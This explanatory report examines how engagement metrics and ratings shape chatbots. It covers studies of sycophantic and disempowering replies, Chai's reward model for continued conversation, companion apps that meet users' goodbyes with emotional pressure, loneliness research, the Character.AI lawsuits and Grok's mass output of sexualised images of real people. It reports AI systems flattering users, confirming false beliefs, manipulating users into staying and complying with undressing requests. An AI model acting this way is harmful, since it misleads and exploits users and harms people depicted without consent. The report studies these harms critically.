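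| What was distorted | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The difference depends on what users know when they rate the conversation. Someone who has just received a ready-to-send message for an ex-partner can judge only whether it reads well. After sending it, they also know how the ex-partner responded and whether the words felt like their own. Some users wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted a false belief instead wrote that Claude had opened their eyes. Some of them had ended relationships or lost money, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to rate it badly.

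In a hypothetical test, a company gives each of two chatbot versions to 1,000 users who want help with a difficult message. Version A writes the message immediately, and version B first asks what the user wants to say. All users rate the answer on the spot, and everyone who later regrets the message had given a thumbs-up, so the ratings don't reflect their regret.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
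| Thumbs-up on the spot | 700 | 620 |
| Users who later regret the message | 200 | 50 |
| Thumbs-up if one in ten of them changes the rating | 680 | 615 |
| Thumbs-up if all of them change it | 500 | 570 |

Version B would win only if most of the regretful users came back. Many people never reopen the conversation, and an A/B test that lasts a few days may end before users have anything to regret. Even if every user came back, the ratings would not reflect false beliefs that users still held.

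The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the table of results suggests. The researchers identified harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give lower ratings. They identified adopted beliefs partly by statements of agreement, which tend to go with higher ratings. For value judgments, they found no genuine example to check their classifier against, so that result is the least reliable. The study also compares conversations that contain signs of harm with conversations in general, so it can't track how the same person's ratings change over time.

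### A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless

Developers seldom train a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They usually train it on scores from a reward model, which the study calls a preference model. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would discourage disempowering replies.

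Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited replies that supported disempowerment, for example by having the user ask the chatbot to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers instructed a model to validate and direct the user, and kept the 360 conversations in which it most reliably gave such replies. They then collected 32 ordinary answers to each conversation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus judged which answers supported disempowerment.

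The test used best-of-n sampling, in which the preference model picked the highest-scoring of n answers. If the model penalised disempowering answers, they would become rarer among the chosen answers as n grew. The researchers drew two reference curves, one for an imaginary preference model that always avoided such answers and one for a model that always chose them. The standard model's curve stayed roughly flat between the two, meaning that choosing by its score did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

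This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, since a model that copied those ratings might have favoured disempowerment. But if a company added another reward signal that did favour it, the preference model would do little to counteract that signal. In the earlier arithmetic, the preference model is like a safety screen that does not respond to V.

The curve may be flat only because Opus made random errors in its verdicts. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that had no apparent difference, and such errors would hide a real preference in either direction. The prompts were also deliberately extreme, so the result does not show how the preference model treats ordinary requests.

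### When users have good reason to defer

In several of the paper's examples, it is hard to see why the higher-scoring answer is worse. In one, a father going through a divorce says his eight-year-old daughter threw her homework on the floor, screamed that she hates him and is crying in her room. He asks what to do that night. The answer labelled as disempowering tells him to wait 10 to 15 minutes, sit near her and let the homework go, and urges him to find a therapist. The other answer gives similar advice, then tells him that he knows his daughter best and asks several questions about his own feelings. The preference model scored the answer labelled as disempowering 1.85 and the other 1.23.

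Many parents would reasonably prefer the first answer. People hire lawyers and ask friends what to do, and an adviser who hands every question back is little help to someone who has to act within the hour. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is often appropriate. But their measure of action distortion potential depends largely on how much a user delegates, so some of the extra thumbs-up ratings may come from people who asked for a decision and got a good one.

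This objection is much weaker for beliefs. A person who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them wants to know the truth, and a false confirmation fails them even if they like it. The case against using thumbs ratings to measure benefit is therefore strongest for reality distortion, which is also the form where ratings stayed high after users had visibly adopted the false belief.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

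The Claude data can't separate the effect of an answer from the character of the person who asked for it, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide who gets which answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. It was published in *Science* after a 2025 preprint.

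The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the poster in each case, but the models affirmed the poster's conduct 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes one case in which someone left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

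In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or challenged them. All participants then rated themselves and the adviser. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on a seven-point scale.

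| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

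In the live chat, participants who used the sycophantic version were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict, but said they were about 13% more likely to return. In letters to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received validation.

The first experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, which made no significant difference to either of the first two measures. In the second experiment, participants who thought the advice came from a person trusted it more and rated its quality higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced both groups about equally. Ratings of trust and quality were therefore a poor guide to how much an answer changed someone's judgment.

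There was no neutral comparison group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The difference in willingness to return could therefore come from the appeal of praise, dislike of criticism, or both. The sycophantic chatbot also may not always have been wrong in the live experiment. In the imagined disputes, a community had judged the user to be in the wrong, but some participants with real conflicts may have been in the right, and for them greater confidence would not be an error.

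Participants also gave these ratings straight after the conversation, before they could see how the real conflict developed. Someone who loses a friend after refusing to apologise may later think differently about the advice, or may blame the friend. Participants who said they intended to return may not have done so.

The live chat's sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots did, so the experiment compared roughly what people were already using with a more critical alternative. If people act on their stated intentions, a company that tested the critical version would see its quality ratings and return rate fall, and would have to accept those declines to launch it.

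## Companion chatbots and the length of conversations

In the experiments on sycophantic advice, participants only said whether they would come back, but companies that run companion chatbots can see whether their users return. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and people use it mainly for the conversation itself. Replika, Character.AI and Chai are examples, and xAI has added companions to its chatbot Grok. Companies usually earn money from such apps through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they have a direct interest in how long and how often people talk to the chatbots.

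Chai Research, the company behind Chai, has described in detail how it made its chatbot hold people's attention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues argue that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. The language models they used are long out of date, but the paper is still an unusually open account of a company using a metric to select replies and testing the result on its own users.

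### A reward for keeping people talking

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers take GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and train it further on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.
2. They go through the app's old conversations and label each of the chatbot's replies. A reply counts as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two. The last replies before a user stopped count as unengaging.
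3. They train a small reward model to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it.
4. In the live app, the chatbot drafts four replies at every turn. The reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score.
5. An A/B test compares this system with the same chatbot without the reward model.

The fourth step is best-of-n sampling, the method from the earlier experiments on over-optimised reward models, with n = 4. The chatbot itself doesn't change. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is, on average, only about one standard deviation above the mean, but the app repeats this selection for every reply.

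The labels cost almost nothing because users create them by using the app. Irvine and colleagues contrast this with paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies. A paid rater can explain what was good about a reply, but a label records only that the user wrote again. The user may have been enjoying the story, answering a question or objecting to something the chatbot wrote.

The researchers also tried two other labels. One came from a button for getting a different reply, on the assumption that people press it when they dislike the one they got. The other came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

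### Longer conversations and returning users

In the main test, Irvine and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to chatbots with one of three reward models or none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Average conversation length | Replies the user asked to replace | Users active on day 30 |
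|---|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% rise would bring the share to about 13%. The paper does not give the actual starting rate.

Because the company assigned users to groups, this is strong evidence that choosing replies by predicted engagement made people talk longer and come back more. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but the company stayed with four because of the cost and delay. Training the reward model on more data also lengthened conversations, and the largest increase the paper reports is 70%.

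The first two rows show that longer conversations can come with a smaller gain in retention. The model that predicted whether users would keep writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest retention gain. The model trained on the replacement button doubled that gain while hardly lengthening conversations. The margins of error are wide, at about 4.5 points on each retention figure, but a team that chose by conversation length alone would have picked the model with the lowest measured retention of the three.

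This result also supports the case for metrics. A request for a different reply is a mild complaint, and a chatbot that draws fewer complaints is probably better at what its users want from it. Some of the gain in retention may therefore be real benefit (B in the earlier arithmetic), though the test can't show how much.

### The conversations that the average left out

Irvine and colleagues tracked conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention. They report no measure of users' well-being and no test of whether the selected replies were safe.

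The main metric also excluded the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations could greatly change the average from one test to the next, so the researchers averaged only conversations with at most 100 messages. This is a sensible way to get a stable number, but it hides the users one would worry about most. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 conversations run to 600 messages and the rest to 20. If a new reward model increases the number of 600-message conversations from 10 to 15, the reported average is still 20.

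The same long conversations probably had a strong influence on the reward model. Its training data contained one example for each reply, so a conversation with thousands of messages supplied thousands of examples, nearly all labelled engaging. If conversation lengths were distributed as they were on that October day, the shortest 500 of every 1,000 conversations would contain at most 5,000 messages in total, while the 12 longest would contain at least 6,000. Unless the researchers rebalanced the data, about 1% of conversations influenced what the model learned to rate as engaging more than the shortest half did.

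The paper looks like an unfinished draft, and some results still have "X%" in place of a number. The missing figures concern details of the set-up and do not affect the retention test. The paper contains good evidence that the metric changed users' behaviour, but no evidence either way about harm.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A chatbot rewarded for continuing conversations has the most to gain when the user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do at that point. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. An app's response to a goodbye therefore reaches its heaviest users most often.

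The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers independently judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

| App | Farewells met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
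| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper emphasises the average for the first five apps, which is 37.4%. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if the user had said nothing.

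Flourish is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. De Freitas and colleagues had expected it to behave differently from the other apps, and they take its result as a sign that manipulative design is avoidable. They are clearly right about that, but one contrasting app can't show that the business model makes the difference, since Flourish also differs from the others in its purpose and in the character it plays.

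De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies in their audit result from optimisation for engagement, developers' instructions or some other effect of training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling to the user because that is its role. Optimisation for engagement also doesn't easily explain the result for Chai, the only company known to have trained a reward model on continued conversation, because Chai had the lowest rate of the five. However, the audit took place about two years after Chai's paper, and the company may have changed its method by then.

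Such a reward could favour clinging replies. Suppose a user writes that they have to go, and the companion replies, "You're leaving already?" If the user answers, "Yes, sorry, I have work tomorrow", the simplest version of Chai's label counts the companion's reply as engaging because the user sent another message. A plain "Good night" would usually end the conversation and count as a failure.

### What emotional pressure does to users

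To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, in an exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

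| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something more ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Holds the user back ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Calls the exit too early ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
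| Pleads ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is so large because almost nobody wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to anger under all five tactics, and also to curiosity when the companion hinted at something more. Users didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, including one in which the user asked, "Are you threatening me?" In about three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite to the chatbot.

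The last column shows the harm to the company. Pleading with users and holding them back made people much more inclined to abandon the app, more willing to speak badly of it, and more likely to think it deserved a lawsuit. A company that tracks retention over several months might therefore remove these replies after finding that they drive customers away.

The reply that hints at something more is harder to catch. It kept people in the conversation longest and did not measurably raise their intention to leave, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. An A/B test on time spent would select it, and a check on retention would probably not flag it. A later experiment with 1,160 people found that it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

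The experiments have limits. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no reason of their own to leave. They met the companion only once, and were asked whether they intended to leave an app that does not exist. De Freitas and colleagues did not study teenagers or people strongly attached to a companion, and they name both groups as subjects for further research. They also did not measure whether the extra minutes harmed anyone.

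### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

A metric that rewards long conversations may do little damage if talking longer doesn't leave people worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial to address this, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (on personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person liked).

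The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, with individual averages from 1 to almost 28 minutes. Those who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, saw other people less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and starting scores. The association with emotional dependence was the largest of the four.

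The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let people decide how long to talk, so the random assignment doesn't make this a causal result. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't remove that effect, since the breakup came later. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of use, so those first measurements may already reflect some of the chatbot's influence.

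Every group in the study used a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The comparison between text and voice is closer to a company's decision because the researchers assigned people to text or voice at random. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for people with text. A company choosing by time spent would launch the voice. At face value, the expressive voice was also healthier, since its users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who talked for the same length of time.

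But comparing people who talked equally long leaves out any harm the voice might cause by making them talk longer, which is the effect that matters for a metric of time spent. The advantage of both voices also shrank among heavier users. Heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

The trial provides little evidence about very heavy use, because most participants stayed near the five minutes the study required and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had used one before scored higher on dependence and problematic use at the end. They may have brought habits from companion apps, or people prone to dependence may be more likely to try such apps.

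Kraut and Yang (2026) provide better evidence on cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They report an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness relative to the shorter one, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI.

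The effect was small and the statistical evidence moderate, with a p-value of 0.03 at the end of the break. Participants also knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Most of them (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. The researchers suggest that practical use may displace chances for contact, as when someone asks a chatbot a question they would otherwise have asked a colleague. A companion chatbot might displace contact in a different way, or provide some of the contact a user lacks.

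### Relief from loneliness

Several studies suggest that companions do relieve loneliness. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarises research that De Freitas led before the farewell studies. That research found that a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a stranger, partly because users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant.

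In another study covered by the same review, people who texted daily with a randomly assigned peer became less lonely than people who texted daily with a companion chatbot. The comparison may have somewhat favored the peers, because they had met briefly in person first and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Still, many isolated people have no willing peer to text, and for them a companion chatbot may be much better than nothing, even if it helps less than a person would.

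These findings concern lighter use, so they don't contradict the evidence on heavy use. In part of De Freitas's earlier research, 314 people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for one week. That was the limit, so the app could not gain anything by prolonging the conversations. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its literature review. Companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, especially for people with little support to begin with.

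Conversation length doesn't show whether a companion chatbot is helping users or isolating them. A housebound widower who talks to a companion for two hours each evening and feels better for it logs the same usage time as a student who talks for two hours and has stopped answering friends. To tell them apart, a company would have to ask users about their lives outside the app, or at least look for signs of withdrawal in their messages.

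### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures or invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. He had formed a deep relationship with the app's chatbots and, according to the lawsuit, felt he had fallen in love with one.

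Garcia's suit concerned the product's design as well as particular replies. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), it alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards to stop her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot that led him to withdraw from his family. It also alleged that the app did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. According to *Megállapodott a Character.AI a pereskedő családokkal*, from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, Garcia also accused the company of making its characters seem human, offering a form of psychotherapy without a licence, and running a product that was unreasonably dangerous for minors.

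If these claims are true, the features that put her son at risk were largely the ones that make a companion engaging. A character that seems human and is always available will probably get more messages than one that regularly reminds the user it is software. But the claims do not establish which metrics Character.AI used when it designed those features, so they are not enough to blame a metric. Chai's metric is well documented, but there is no measurement of whether it led to harm.

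Other families sued too. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The terms were not public when the agreement was announced. HWSW points out that, because the cases were settled, they set no precedent on when a chatbot's provider is liable for the chatbot's output. No court in these five cases decided whether the app had contributed to a death. The suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT raise similar questions and are still open.

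Character.AI had already changed its product in November 2025, when it stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots and introduced a new tool to estimate users' ages. It also added a notice reminding people that they are not talking to a real person. The age limit changes who can use the model and how, but not the model itself. It also gives up the time minors spent in open-ended conversations, which a company guided only by engagement would be unlikely to do. Its effect depends on how well the age checks work and where teenagers go instead.

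Engagement can also be a poor proxy for commercial success. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company described its user base as "large and engaged" but said that it could not generate enough cash to continue in its present form. It blamed high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and the demands of regulators.

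Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the company, its product or its users' data would have to address unresolved safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states claimed the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks. The court had not ruled on that claim, and the states reserved the right to object later. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the company hoped to complete a sale by the end of the year and would shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer.

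## Grok and the count of active seconds

Chai trained a reward model to choose replies that kept people talking. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to get people to use its chatbot Grok for longer, mainly by adding features and relaxing the chatbot's limits. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, traces how this happened. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, the social network it owned, and obtained internal documents. Some of their sources spoke anonymously. SpaceX has since bought xAI and renamed it, most recently as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

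### From a metric to companions and image editing

In spring 2025, while Musk still held a post in the US government, xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which oversees the hundreds of people who label Grok's outputs to improve them. The waiver asked team members to accept that they would work with sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing material. Some of them took it as a sign that the company would now produce whatever attracted and kept users.

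After leaving the government in May, Musk spent much of his time at xAI's offices. Grok then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's store. Two people told the reporters that Musk repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking with Grok. A chatbot that settles a question in one reply scores lower on this metric than one that takes ten.

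xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer that rule had changed, according to two people. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen users ask Grok to undress someone in a photo since the spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. That is one worker's recollection, not a measurement.

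A few weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Source code from Grok's website, which the reporters verified, contains instructions for Ani to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to be extremely jealous and possessive. xAI instructed another companion to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. In the audit of companion apps described earlier, nobody could tell whether clinging replies came from training or from a developer's instructions, but Ani's written instructions called for such behavior. Common Sense Media found that the app also sends notifications to bring users back and rewards "streaks" of use.

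X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. X mostly detected child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, a method that does not recognise newly edited photos. In June 2025, a public post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

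For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the team had about six people by the end of the year. Both figures could be right if the team grew late in the year. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month, xAI built its image editor into X and made it available to everyone with an account.

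### Counting the images

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok's public account on X posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports these counts from a company that collects posts on X. Many users were asking Grok to undress real women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

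The Times team and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Center is a nonprofit that has long criticised Musk's companies, and Musk sued it in 2023, so far unsuccessfully. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's figures.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
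|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | Two AI models, with a manual check of some posts | AI-assisted classification |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
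| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The estimates differ partly because the Center counted more kinds of people, and its definition included anyone in swimwear or underwear. Neither total is limited to images made without consent, and SpaceDaily points out that the Center did not say how many of its images were nonconsensual. Its total could include a holiday photo that a user asked Grok to edit of themselves. But two separate analyses found well over a million sexualised images in less than two weeks, so the scale is not in serious doubt.

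The figure for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture add to the uncertainty. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

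Most of the people this harmed were not using Grok at the time; someone else had uploaded their photo. A metric of use doesn't count the harm to them, and neither would a perfect measure of how much Grok benefits its users. True value in the earlier arithmetic depended only on what happens to users, so it would need another term for everyone else.

On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and that the app entered Apple's top ten. Neither figure measures active seconds. News coverage of the scandal probably accounts for some of the downloads, and Musk was also promoting a new model.

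### What the company restricted, and when

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Critics objected that the company was now charging for the abuse. In mid-January X stopped everyone from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from creating such images in countries where they are illegal, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports.

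These limits had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. xAI had promised to restrict the app too, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still create the forbidden images there. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that Reuters found Grok sexualised photos even when the user stated that the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

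### Regulators and courts

*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that authorities in at least eight countries had taken some action by late January. Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access after X added safeguards. Indonesia made access conditional on technical and legal changes. In India, X blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts after a government warning, but officials wanted the company to address the underlying policy.

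An Amsterdam court took the strongest action, prohibiting Grok from creating child abuse material or nude images of people without their consent. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия* reports that the court considered it proven that users could get around the filters despite the company's safeguards.

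The two largest European investigations remained unresolved at last report. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January. It decided, on 3 February according to Digital Policy Alert, that the law did not let it investigate images made in the standalone Grok app. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, but it had not yet decided whether X broke the law. But because of its talks with the company, users in Britain can no longer make or view pornographic images in the standalone app, and Ani no longer holds sexually explicit conversations with them.

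The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok before deploying it. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the wave of images, according to tportal's *EK traži od X-a da sačuva sve dokumente*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote on 3 December that the new case was still a test to come. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports and had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk in one of them. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week as her article.

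The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued the companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Three teenagers in Tennessee had filed a class action in March. California has been investigating since January, but Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, found no update since then. Both state suits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what happened inside xAI.

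### The share of explicit use

In June 2026 The Information reported, citing two former employees, that explicit material made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, including pornographic images and videos, erotic stories and sexual role-play. Many outlets repeated the estimate without a separate source, and no later estimate has replaced it. Engadget's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* adds that an internal analysis had found a "significant proportion" of such requests even to Grok's coding model, which some people used because it was cheaper.

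SpaceX could publish the share of Grok's traffic that is explicit, but it has not. Its investor documents list 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*, but don't give the number that were explicit. The explicit share of traffic might also differ from the explicit share of active seconds, because an hour of role-play and a single image request could count very differently in the two measures. Most explicit use may be lawful use by adults that involves no real person's photo.

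Even lawful explicit use can make safeguards harder to add later. In a made-up example, people spend 100 million minutes a day with a chatbot, 10 million of them on explicit material. The company then adds companions and relaxes its rules. Ordinary use stays the same, but explicit use rises to 110 million minutes, which takes it from 10% of the total to 55%.

| | Before the new features | After |
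|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use (million minutes a day) | 90 | 90 |
| Explicit use (million minutes a day) | 10 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
| Drop in the total if a filter blocks a tenth of explicit use | 1% | 5.5% |
| Drop in the total if the company blocks all explicit use | 10% | 55% |

The filter in the fourth row might target only images of real people and block some lawful material by mistake. Before the change, a manager could accept the drop it caused as negligible, but afterwards the same filter causes a drop that the whole company would notice. According to Engadget, xAI's engineers struggled with a version of this problem because they had to allow sexual conversations while blocking anything that might involve children. They reportedly found no quick fix.

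The new users also influence later decisions. They make up more of both groups in any A/B test, so a version of the chatbot that suits them is more likely to win. The company's labellers also see more of their conversations. Siddiqui and colleagues describe staff who suddenly encountered a stream of sexual audio while training Grok to take part in such exchanges. So the choice of features and the resulting mix of users can both affect later training.

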